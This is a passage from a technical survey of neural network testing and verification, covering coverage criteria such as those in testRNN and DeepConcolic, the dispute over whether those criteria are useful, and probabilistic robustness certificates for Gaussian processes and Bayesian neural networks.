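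On the same digit classifier and with the same criterion, the share of adversarial tests fell from 13.93% to 0.53% when distance was measured by the number of changed pixels (up to 100). This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a network with high coverage and a low share of adversarial tests counts as robust. The share is also not a probability of failure, because DeepConcolic constructs its tests rather than drawing them at random from a known distribution.

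The Lipschitz tests gave the most useful result for the verifiers. For one MNIST image, Sun and colleagues generated a million random pairs of nearby inputs, and the steepest slope among them was 3.23. DeepConcolic found a slope of 10.38. Random sampling therefore underestimated the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at least three, which is a good reason to be cautious about programs such as DeepGO when they estimate the constant as they run.

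### testRNN: coverage over time

A recurrent network reads its input in steps, such as the words of a review or the frames of a video, and carries a memory from each step to the next. Coverage criteria for image classifiers do not account for this memory. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool that measures it in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the most common type of recurrent network. The first author is Wei Huang, a colleague of Xiaowei Huang at Liverpool. Xiaowei Huang is also a co-author, as is James Sharp of Dstl.

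At each step $t$, an LSTM cell updates a long-term memory $c_t$ and produces an output $h_t$, which also serves as its short-term memory:

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\tilde c_t$ is new information computed from the current input and the previous output. The other three quantities are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ how much new information enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory passes to the output.

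The fullest account of the method is Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, again with Wei Huang as first author. It defines three criteria:

- Boundary coverage requires a gate's average value to reach an extreme at each step. For the forget gate, a high value means that the cell keeps nearly all of its memory.
- Step-wise coverage requires a large change in the short-term memory between one step and the next.
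- Temporal coverage requires the memory to follow many different courses over a longer period.

For step-wise coverage, testRNN sums the positive and negative components of $h_t$ separately. Suppose the output goes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.6, 0.1). The positive sum rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the negative sum falls from −0.2 to −0.6, so the change is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. The sum of all components is 0.4 both times, so using it would give a change of 0.

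For temporal coverage, testRNN records a summary of the memory at every step, cuts the resulting curve into five segments and averages each one. It labels each average *a*, *b* or *c* according to its range, so the curve becomes a five-letter word such as *acbab*. Coverage is the share of the $3^5 = 243$ possible words that the tests produce.

The tool generates tests by altering existing inputs. It adds random noise to images, and in film reviews it replaces words with synonyms or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. Wei Huang and colleagues state that these operations preserve the meaning, which is doubtful for deletion, since removing "not" from a review can reverse it. The third kind of input, text strings that describe molecules, avoids this problem because the same molecule can have many valid strings, and the network should give the same answer for all of them.

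When random changes stop improving coverage, a genetic algorithm takes over. It keeps the tests that come closest to meeting an unmet requirement, alters them and repeats the process. This reverses the original design, in which testRNN avoided using its criteria as targets. The 2019 tool paper gives the reason as preventing "gaming against criteria" and cites advice to that effect from two experts on MC/DC.

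The experiments compare random changes alone with the targeted search, and each cell lists the two figures in that order.

| Network | Tests | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 52%, 100% | 66%, 79% | 226, 244 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 40%, 58% | 77%, 82% | 308, 367 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 95% | 812, 834 |
| Video clips | 10,000 | 90%, 100% | 31%, 66% | 3,613, 4,201 |

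Coverage often rose a great deal, while the number of adversarial examples rose by 3% to 19%. On the digits, step-wise coverage almost doubled, but the targeted search found only 18 more adversarial examples. Its adversarial examples came from 32 different original digits, compared with 18 without targeting.

Boundary and temporal coverage were better than neuron coverage at revealing a narrow set of tests. With 5,000 tests derived from a single digit class, boundary coverage was 10% and temporal coverage 38%, but neuron coverage was already 93%, which gave little sign that the other nine digits were missing. With all ten classes, boundary coverage rose to 95% and temporal coverage to 79%.

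Wei Huang and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern. Adding images with the pattern to the training data raised step-wise coverage for the digit 0 from 18% to 25%. Adding ordinary test images did not change coverage, and neither kind of image changed it for a classifier without a backdoor. The pattern therefore caused activity in the cell that normal images did not. However, the experiment started with images that already contained the pattern, which a real tester would first have to find.

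The main rival tools come from another group. *DeepCruiser* (2018) summarises a recurrent network as an abstract Markov decision process, the kind of model that PRISM analyses, and measures how many of its states and transitions the tests visit. Wei Huang and colleagues compared testRNN with a related tool, DeepStellar, running 100,000 tests of the digit classifier with each. DeepStellar found at most 1,661 adversarial examples. testRNN found 1,830, but it found 1,778 with random changes alone, so most of its advantage came from how it altered images rather than from its coverage criteria.

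### The case against coverage

Sun, Huang, Kroening and the three Dstl researchers were scheduled to demonstrate DeepConcolic on 31 May 2019 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper by Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), followed half an hour later in the same session.

A coverage criterion divides a program's behaviour into compartments and requires a test from each. This makes sense if some compartments contain faults and others do not, as with the branches of an ordinary program. Li and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments that adversarial examples are spread throughout the compartments defined by neural network criteria, while natural images are very sparse in them. If so, a test from a new compartment is no more likely to reveal a fault than another test from one already tested. They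 attribute the faults reported by coverage tools to the tools' search for adversarial examples rather than to high coverage.

The design of DeepConcolic makes this explanation plausible. Its solver looks for the nearest input that meets each requirement, so it produces many slightly altered images, and adversarial examples are common among these. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a search that makes equally small changes but ignores coverage. Neither of the two DeepConcolic papers from 2018 includes such a comparison for its structural criteria. The testRNN results come closest to this comparison, and they show a small benefit.

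Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment. They added a term to two standard attacks that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, which tends to increase neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered cars. They then tested whether sets with higher coverage were better in three respects.

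| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains more natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A strong correlation here means at least 0.7. The results depended heavily on the network. With one of the attacks, the correlation between coverage and errors was 0.76 for one digit classifier and −0.23 for a similar one.

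One of their demonstrations shows why the balance is lost. They took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to increase neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to increase coverage is to alter images so that the network classifies them as 8s. They also found that DeepXplore and a similar tool had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

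This experiment also has limits. The extra term competes with the attack's goal, so giving it more weight will tend to make the attack less successful whether or not coverage matters. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at the highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only neuron coverage, and they describe their result as a lack of correlation without calling neuron coverage useless. They argue, for example, that a single picture containing both a car and a stop sign could activate the neurons for both, so that no test shows one without the other. That picture alone would not satisfy SS coverage, which requires one condition neuron to change sign while the others keep theirs.

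Other studies reached similar conclusions, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues used a coverage-guided tool to generate images and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the 2020 study found that higher coverage did not produce better networks and that the tool was less effective than a standard gradient attack.

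### Replies, and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

The Liverpool group replied in the final version of the testRNN article, from May 2021. Wei Huang and colleagues accept that a coverage criterion need not correlate strongly with adversarial examples, which they consider just one type of defect. In their view, coverage is meant to produce varied and natural tests, so that developers find different kinds of fault and fix those that matter in practice. They place coverage with debugging, which looks for as many faults as possible, rather than with operational testing, which follows the inputs expected in use and which they consider the only way to gain confidence in reliability.

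This position is reasonable, but it gives up the main evidence in the earlier papers, which had cited the adversarial examples they found as proof that the criteria were useful. The new evidence is thin, since it covers only two digits. For these, testRNN's adversarial examples pointed in more varied directions than those from a gradient attack and were less than half as far from the original. The comparison again involves the whole tool, not only its criteria.

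A more general defence came from *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), which considers the MC/DC variants the state of the art among structural criteria. It found that structural criteria complement those that compare a test with the training data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which Sun co-wrote, makes the practical argument that structural coverage is more likely to be used in certifying safety-critical systems because regulators already know this kind of measure from ordinary software. That may well be true, but familiarity is not evidence that the measure works for neural networks, and if the critics are right, it would make a misleading number easier to accept.

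By 2025 there were more coverage criteria, but the dispute was still unresolved. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* credits Sun and colleagues with pioneering concolic testing for neural networks, but describes the approach as limited by its "relatively shallow representation" of what a network does, because it targets only neuron activation.

Newer criteria have more basic problems. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues presented at ICSE in 2023, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review for ICSE 2026, points out that this measure can fall when tests are added and can depend on their order. Statement coverage and MC/DC have neither defect. The review also questions the method used in the original experiments to decide which test sets were better. Without a reliable method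 for this, no criterion can be shown to work.

Researchers now apply the same criteria to language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) examines whether neuron coverage reflects a test set's ability to reveal errors, its diversity and its fairness, and whether coverage can guide the generation of better tests. On the first question, it found that adversarial inputs increase coverage significantly more than ordinary ones do. Supporters of coverage had reported the same for image classifiers in 2018. This result means that tests which cause failures tend to activate new neurons, but critics question whether looking for tests that activate new neurons is a good way to find failures.

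## Robustness certificates for Gaussian processes

Unlike a coverage score, which describes a set of tests, a robustness certificate applies to every input in a region. In 2018 the Oxford group began computing certificates for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The function's values at any list of inputs have a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions. The kernel $k(x,x')$ determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and usually gives nearby inputs similar values.

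Training keeps the functions that fit the data. If the data are exact values $\mathbf{y}$ at $N$ inputs, and the average before training is zero, the posterior at any input $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \Sigma(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ those between $x$ and the training inputs. Take the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and a single observation, $f(0)=1$. The mean is then $e^{-x^2/2}$ and the variance $1-e^{-x^2}$. At $x=0.5$ they are 0.88 and 0.22. At $x=2$, far from the data, the mean has dropped to 0.14 and the variance has risen to 0.98.

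These formulas are a good reason to start with Gaussian processes. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, point out that a Bayesian neural network's posterior generally has no such exact form. The subject was also close to recent work by Luca Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti on reachability and model checking for other random processes.

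### The probability of a large change nearby

The paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, concerns a test input $x^*$ and a box $T$ of inputs around it. Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability that a function $f$ drawn from the posterior falls by more than $\delta$ somewhere in the box:

$$\phi = P\big(\exists x' \in T:\ f(x^*) - f(x') > \delta\big).$$

The variance at each input is not enough to determine the probability that every input in the box is safe. In the paper's example, ten inputs are each independently safe with probability 0.85, so all ten are safe with probability $0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$. A Gaussian process's values at neighbouring inputs are far from independent, but the box contains infinitely many inputs.

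The Borell-TIS inequality, a standard result about the maximum of a Gaussian process, deals with all of them at once. Let $E$ be the expected size of the largest fall in the box and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of $f(x^*) - f(x)$. If $\delta > E$, then

$$\phi \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta - E)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $E = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1.5$, the bound is $e^{-1/0.2} = e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Lowering $\delta$ to 1 raises the bound to 29%, and the inequality gives no bound when $\delta$ is 0.5 or less.

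In practice nobody knows $E$, so Cardelli and colleagues replace it with an upper limit. They add the largest fall in the posterior mean to a version of Dudley's entropy integral,

$$12\int_0^{s/2} \sqrt{m\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m\,K D}{z}+1\right)}\;dz.$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs that vary, $D$ is the side of the box, and $s$ is the largest standard deviation of the difference between the function's values at any two points in the box. $K$ limits how fast this standard deviation grows with distance. The integral adds up, over finer and finer scales, how many small patches it takes to cover the box, because more patches mean more chances for an unusually large fall.

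This limit is very cautious. Since $s$ can't exceed $\sqrt m\,KD$, the whole term is at least about $8.1\sqrt m\,s$. In the numerical example $s$ is at least $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so the term is at least 2.6 even if only one input varies. The theorem therefore can't produce the value $E=0.5$ used above, and it gives no bound for a threshold of 1.5. With ten inputs, the threshold must be above 8. The theorem is useful only where the posterior is nearly certain about how the function changes across the box.

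Cardelli and colleagues compared their bounds with simulation on a regression problem with two input variables, drawing 10,000 functions and evaluating each at 2,025 points around the test input. The bounds were closer to the simulation results around a test input where the variance was low. Simulation tends to underestimate the risk, because a function can cross the threshold between grid points. Cardelli and colleagues called the bounds "tight" in the preprint's abstract but dropped the word from the published one.

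### Very wide neural networks

Gaussian processes also describe the output of a fully connected neural network with random weights, in the limit where its hidden layers are infinitely wide. Each neuron after the first hidden layer adds up contributions from every neuron in the layer before, and a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normally distributed. The kernel of the Gaussian process depends on the number of layers. For ReLU networks without bias terms, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have correlation 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.49 after two.

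Cardelli and colleagues used such kernels to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000, and most of the analysis used a model trained on 1,000 images and corresponding to a network with two hidden layers. They certified 14 patches from three test images, choosing the patches with SIFT, the algorithm that also guided the search used before DeepGame. When they let each pixel change by 0.15 instead of 0.05, the bound on the failure probability almost doubled for some patches and barely changed for others. A patch's SIFT strength had no clear relation to its robustness. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for caution about the earlier search, which favours pixels near strong keypoints.

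They also looked for the most uncertain image near each test image. Its variance relative to the original's rose with more training data, but fell quickly and then levelled off as the number of layers increased from one to ten. Some defences against adversarial examples reject inputs with high uncertainty, and this result suggests that such defences work less well for deep networks.

These results are exact for the Gaussian process but only approximate for a real network, which has finite width. Cardelli and colleagues do not bound the resulting error. The Gaussian process also corresponds to a Bayesian neural network, so the certificate does not carry over to an ordinary trained classifier.

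### Bounding the predicted class probability

A regression model's output can be any number, but a classifier has to produce a probability. A Gaussian process classifier passes $f$ through an S-shaped function $\sigma$ and averages over the posterior:

$$\pi(x) = \int \sigma(f)\,\mathcal N\big(f \mid \mu(x),\Sigma(x)\big)\,df.$$

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for computing the lowest and highest values of $\pi$ over a box to within a chosen error $\epsilon$. The paper appeared at AISTATS, a machine learning conference, in 2020. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patane, Blaas and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to regression and adds exact formulas for more cases.

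The resulting bounds hold with certainty because averaging over the posterior removes the randomness before the search begins. They apply to the averaged prediction, whereas the 2018 method bounds the probability that a single function drawn from the posterior is stable across the whole box. They also apply to an approximate model, because the exact posterior is not normal for classification data and Blaas and colleagues use a normal approximation to it.

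The method first bounds $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ over the box. It places one straight line below each kernel function and one above, like the two lines around a ReLU curve. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so its lower bound uses the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. Finding the exact minimum of the variance is NP-hard, so Blaas and colleagues compute a safe lower bound by solving $2N+1$ linear programs.

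If $\sigma$ is the probit function, which is the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, the integral simplifies to $\Phi\big(\mu/\sqrt{1+\Sigma}\big)$. If the mean lies between 0.6 and 1.2 across a box and the variance between 0.21 and 0.44, the class probability is at least $\Phi(0.6/\sqrt{1.44}) = 0.69$ and at most $\Phi(1.2/\sqrt{1.21}) = 0.86$. The lower bound is above 0.5, so the classifier predicts the same class for every input in the box.

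The minimum may be higher than 0.69, since the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs. Branch and bound narrows this gap by splitting the box:

| Part of the box | Mean | Variance | Lower bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.21 to 0.44 | 0.691 |
| Left half | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.704 |
| Right half | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 0.773 |

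If the program evaluates the classifier at a point in the left half and gets 0.707, the minimum is between 0.704 and 0.707. The program can then ignore the right half, because every probability there is at least 0.773. It keeps splitting the part with the lowest bound until the gap between the bounds on the minimum is below $\epsilon$. Blaas and colleagues prove that this takes finitely many steps, and the bounds are valid even if the program stops earlier.

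With two classes and the probit function, the predicted class changes only where the mean changes sign. The variance affects the classifier's confidence but not its prediction, so a user who only wants to rule out adversarial examples can ignore it.

### Experiments

The journal version covers five main data sets.

| Data | Task | Inputs to the model | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | two clusters of points | 2 | 98% accuracy |
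| SPAM | spam or ordinary email | 11, selected from 57 | 93% accuracy |
| MNIST38 | handwritten 3 or 8 | 14 × 14 pixels | 98% accuracy |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt or shirt | 14 × 14 pixels | 90% accuracy |
| Water Quality | regression with 14 outputs | 16 | average error 0.15 |

For the two sets of images, only pixels selected by SIFT could change. Blaas and colleagues measured running times on a laptop for 50 digits, with a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.025$. When each pixel could move by 0.25 in either direction, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels could change. When each pixel could move only half as far, runs with ten pixels still took only a few seconds. The tolerance had less effect. With five pixels, the average stayed under 2 seconds when $\epsilon$ was reduced to 0.01.

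Attacks made some of these models look more robust than they were. A gradient-based attack failed on one of the synthetic points because the gradient there leads away from the class boundary. The attack also failed on two digits for which the certified bounds proved that adversarial examples existed, even when it could set the selected pixels to any value. Patane and colleagues added the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack, which also sometimes underestimated the worst case.

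Robustness also depended on how the normal approximation was computed. The Laplace method fits a normal distribution at the posterior's peak, while expectation propagation fits the mean and variance to the whole posterior. Blaas and colleagues measured how far each was from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method they treat as the gold standard. They then compared the average width of the range of class probabilities around 50 test points, where a narrow range means a robust model.

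| Data | Laplace, distance from gold standard | Expectation propagation, distance | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | 1.04 | 0.14 | expectation propagation, about 5 times |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 | expectation propagation, by the smallest margin |
| MNIST38 | 0.52 | 0.32 | expectation propagation, about 5 times |

They conclude that more accurate inference makes the model more robust. Three data sets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the relation is not proportional. A modest gain in accuracy on MNIST38 came with the same fivefold difference as a much larger gain on Synthetic2D. The figures also need to be read alongside the accuracy, because a classifier that gives every input a probability of 50% has a range of zero and would count as perfectly robust. Robustness also improved when the kernel's parameters were trained for more rounds, from 10 to 100. In deep networks,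 greater accuracy has often come with less robustness.

### Limits on inputs, classes and data

None of these experiments certifies a whole image against changes to every pixel. Like DeepGO, branch and bound takes exponential time in the number of inputs that vary, and its running time already jumps after seven pixels. With more than two classes, the time is also exponential in the number of classes, because the method has to divide the space of possible function values into about $1/\epsilon^m$ cells for $m$ classes. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is a million cells for three classes and $10^{20}$ for all ten digits.

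Certifying a Gaussian process also takes more computation as the training set grows, because the model uses every training point in each prediction. Verifiers for ordinary networks do not have this problem, since a network's size is fixed before training. Exact training takes time proportional to $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of training points, and the optimisation problems for the variance also grow with $N$. Regression takes much less computation to certify because it needs only the mean.

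Sparse Gaussian processes reduce this computation by summarising the data in a smaller set of inducing points. Patane and colleagues tested three kinds, with up to 7,500 training points and 100 to 500 inducing points. For two of them, more training data generally made the model more robust, though one of the two became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 training points. The third, DTC, became slightly less robust on digits and stayed about the same on clothes. The number of inducing points made little difference, which is encouraging because the certificate's bounds only need to account for those points.

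### Work in 2025 and 2026

By 2019 the Oxford group had also begun to certify Bayesian neural networks through the distribution over their weights. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) describes robustness guarantees for Gaussian processes as "relatively underexplored" and says the 2020 method bounds the standard posterior's predictions. The 2025 paper instead changes the posterior to make it robust from the start, then bounds the posterior's error on new data under attack.

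The closest technical successor comes from engineering optimisation. In *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*, Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026) look for the exact minimum of the posterior mean over a box. Engineers need this minimum when a Gaussian process stands in for a slow simulation, and a robustness certificate for regression requires the same calculation. They observe that earlier exact methods slow down as training points accumulate, because every point adds a term to bound and the errors add up. Their program, PALM-Mean, uses tight piecewise-linear bounds only for the terms that matter most in the current part of the box, and formulas that are quicker to compute for the rest. It scaled better than general-purpose exact solvers, particularly with more training points. It does not bound the variance, so it would not replace the whole classification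 method.

Control engineers often learn a machine's behaviour as a Gaussian process and need to know how far the learned model may be from the real machine. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a 2025 review, covers bounds on this error, many of which hold with a stated probability. The Oxford certificates instead concern how much the model's prediction changes when its input does. A controller may need both kinds of guarantee, since a stable prediction can still be wrong.

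## Robustness certificates for Bayesian neural networks

Training a Bayesian neural network uses Bayes' rule to turn a prior distribution over the weights into a posterior. Each set of weights $w$ drawn from the posterior gives an ordinary network $f^w$. To classify an image, the Bayesian network averages the class probabilities of all these networks and picks the class with the highest average.

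Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network, so every certificate applies to an approximation. Variational inference usually gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of the network at random. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weights and approaches the exact posterior as the number of samples grows, but it takes too much computation for large networks.

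### The posterior and the decision

Let $T$ be a box of inputs around a given image. The posterior safety probability, $P_{\text{safe}}$, is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output everywhere in $T$. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses the term decision robustness for a separate property, that the network's averaged decision is right everywhere in $T$.

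Neither property implies the other. Suppose there are two classes and the posterior consists of three equally likely networks, each 90% confident in every answer. Each network is wrong at one input in the box, and that input is different for each network. The posterior safety probability is then zero. But at least two networks are right at any input, so the right class has an average probability of at least $(0.9+0.9+0.1)/3 = 0.63$, and the decision is robust.

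Now suppose networks with 60% of the posterior mass classify the whole box correctly but with only 55% confidence, while the other 40% give the right class a probability of 0.1 at one input. The average at that input is $0.6 \cdot 0.55 + 0.4 \cdot 0.1 = 0.37$, so the decision is wrong although the posterior safety probability is 0.6. Decision robustness is therefore the right measure for someone who uses the averaged network, and the posterior safety probability is right for someone who uses a single network drawn from the posterior.

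### Sampling networks and checking each one

The group's first method, presented in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019), estimates the posterior safety probability by sampling. It repeatedly draws a set of weights and runs a verifier on the resulting ordinary network. The estimate is the share of networks that pass.

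Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples. For the estimate to be within $\theta$ of the true probability, except with probability $\gamma$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

An error of 0.05 at 99% confidence requires $200 \ln 200$, or about 1,060, networks. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the image. Halving the error quadruples the number of networks, while raising the confidence to 99.9% only increases it to about 1,520.

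This is statistical model checking, the simulation method described earlier for Markov chains, except that each sample is a whole network instead of one run of a random system. Cardelli and colleagues took their stopping rule from a 2018 statistical model checking algorithm by Jegourel, Sun and Dong. The rule matters more here because verifying a network can be much slower than simulating a run. After each sample, the program recalculates how many it needs. If the probability is clearly close to 0 or 1, it can stop early by using Massart's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's. With both $\theta$ and $\gamma$ set to 0.075, as in the experiments, Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 networks. Massart's requires at most 181 once the probability is known with enough confidence to be above 0.9.

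The confidence level covers only sampling error, so the result also depends on the verifier. One experiment used DeepGO, whose verdicts are proofs only if its Lipschitz constant is valid. Because DeepGO is slow when many inputs can vary, Cardelli and colleagues let only a small patch of each image change and used a network with 512 hidden neurons to distinguish ones from sevens. In the other experiments, they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks. They then estimated the probability that a sampled network withstands the attack, which may be higher than the probability that it is safe.

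The attacks allowed much larger tests, including one on a traffic-sign classifier with about 4.3 million parameters. On 50 MNIST digits, the analysis averaged two minutes per image. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so up to 3.75 of the 50 estimates could be expected to be off by more than 0.075.

The choice of posterior approximation made a large difference. With Monte Carlo dropout, the estimated safety probability on the patches dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 as the requirement became stricter, as it would if the posterior were almost a single network. With HMC, it fell gradually. Dropout did better against weak attacks and HMC against strong ones, but HMC was sometimes less accurate.

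### Adding up boxes of safe weights

A year later the group replaced the estimate with a bound that holds with certainty. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the fact that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior mass of all the weights that make the network safe on $T$. The exact set of safe weights is too complicated to compute, so their program looks for boxes inside it:

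1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight move up or down by a margin.
3. Push the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network together, using bound propagation.
4. Keep the weight box if every possible output is acceptable, and discard it otherwise.

The posterior mass of the boxes it keeps is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. If the weights are independent and normal, with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the mass of a box with sides $[l_j, u_j]$ is

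$$\prod_j \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, where $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Inputs lie between 1 and 1.2, and the output must be at least 0.5. The smallest and largest products of two ranges occur at their end points, so the program only has to multiply those. With a margin of 0.5, three draws of $w$ might give these boxes.

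| Weight drawn | Box | Possible outputs | Result | Posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.8 | keep | 68% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.4 | keep | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.68 | discard | – |

The first box proves that the posterior safety probability is at least 68%. The second overlaps the first, so the program must not add its full 48%, which would give 116%. Together the two boxes cover the weights from 0.5 to 2, which have a mass of 82%. The true probability is 84%, because every weight above 0.5 is safe. The third box is mostly safe, but the program discards all of it because part of it lies below 0.5.

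The 2023 paper adds an upper bound on the safety probability, using boxes in which every weight fails. A weight is unsafe if it fails on even one input, and an adversarial attack can find such an input. At $x=1$, every weight between 0 and 0.5 gives too low an output. These weights have a total probability of 13.6%, so the safety probability is at most 86.4%.

Real networks are much harder because the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons has about 102,000 weights and biases. A single box that holds half the posterior must extend 4.5 standard deviations in both directions for each one. Bound propagation must then prove the network safe even if all the weights move that far at once in the worst combination. This is realistic only if the standard deviations are so small that the Bayesian network is almost an ordinary one.

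### The published figures and a correction

The 2020 experiments included a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Wicker and colleagues reported safety probabilities of at least 0.97 for four properties. Calculations with plain ranges took between 26 seconds and just over two minutes per property. Those with linear bounds took about five times as long and gave slightly higher probabilities.

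On MNIST, they let each pixel change by 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and by 0.001 for networks with two. A change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of the step between adjacent levels of a 256-level pixel, so no other digital image lies in that region. For a network with two layers of 512 neurons, they reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

The published values were also too high. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the method was right but the program combined the boxes incorrectly. Suppose there are two weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. One box contains all the points where both weights are negative, and the other contains all the points where both are positive. Each box has a mass of 1/4, so the total is 1/2. But the program combined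 the boxes one weight at a time, and together the boxes cover every value of each weight, so it would have returned $1 \times 1 = 1$.

With the error corrected, the average bound for the network with two layers of 512 neurons was 22%. Batten and colleagues also point out that the weights of the 2020 networks had standard deviations of only about 0.00001.

The 2023 paper reports much larger experiments. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of a horizontal collision avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and computed both bounds for each in 61 hours. They classified 74% of the regions as safe (a probability above 0.98) and 21% as unsafe (below 0.05). They also certified the decisions for 53.8% of 250 images of two kinds of traffic sign when each colour value could change by 2 of its 256 levels.

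These results don't fit the settings in the paper. For the collision avoidance networks, the program used five weight boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. Each box contains 98.76% of each weight's distribution, so with 1,000 independent weights it contains $0.9876^{1000}$, or about four millionths, of the posterior. The networks have more than 1,000 weights, so five of these boxes can't prove a safety probability above 0.98. Either the paper misstates the settings or the program again calculated too large a mass. The traffic-sign results have the same problem, with only three boxes for a network of 471,000 parameters.

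HMC avoids this calculation because it represents the posterior as a finite list of networks, and the program can check each one separately. In the collision avoidance test, the upper and lower bounds on the averaged class probability differed by 0.11 on average and by 0.72 in the worst case. The guarantee covers this list of networks, which may differ from the exact posterior.

### Growing the boxes

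Batten and colleagues also improved the search by replacing the fixed margin with one that grows. Their program starts with a small box around the sampled weights and enlarges it until bound propagation can no longer prove it safe. A second version uses the network's gradient to find directions in which a weight can move without making the output less safe, and extends the box further in those directions. In the one-weight example, suppose the box around $w=1$ grows by 0.1 downwards and 0.3 upwards at each step. After five steps it runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and has a mass of 84.0%, close to the true 84.1%.

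The table compares the average bounds for some of their networks. The averages include the images that each network misclassifies. All three methods used the same number of bound propagation runs.

| MNIST network | Largest change per pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
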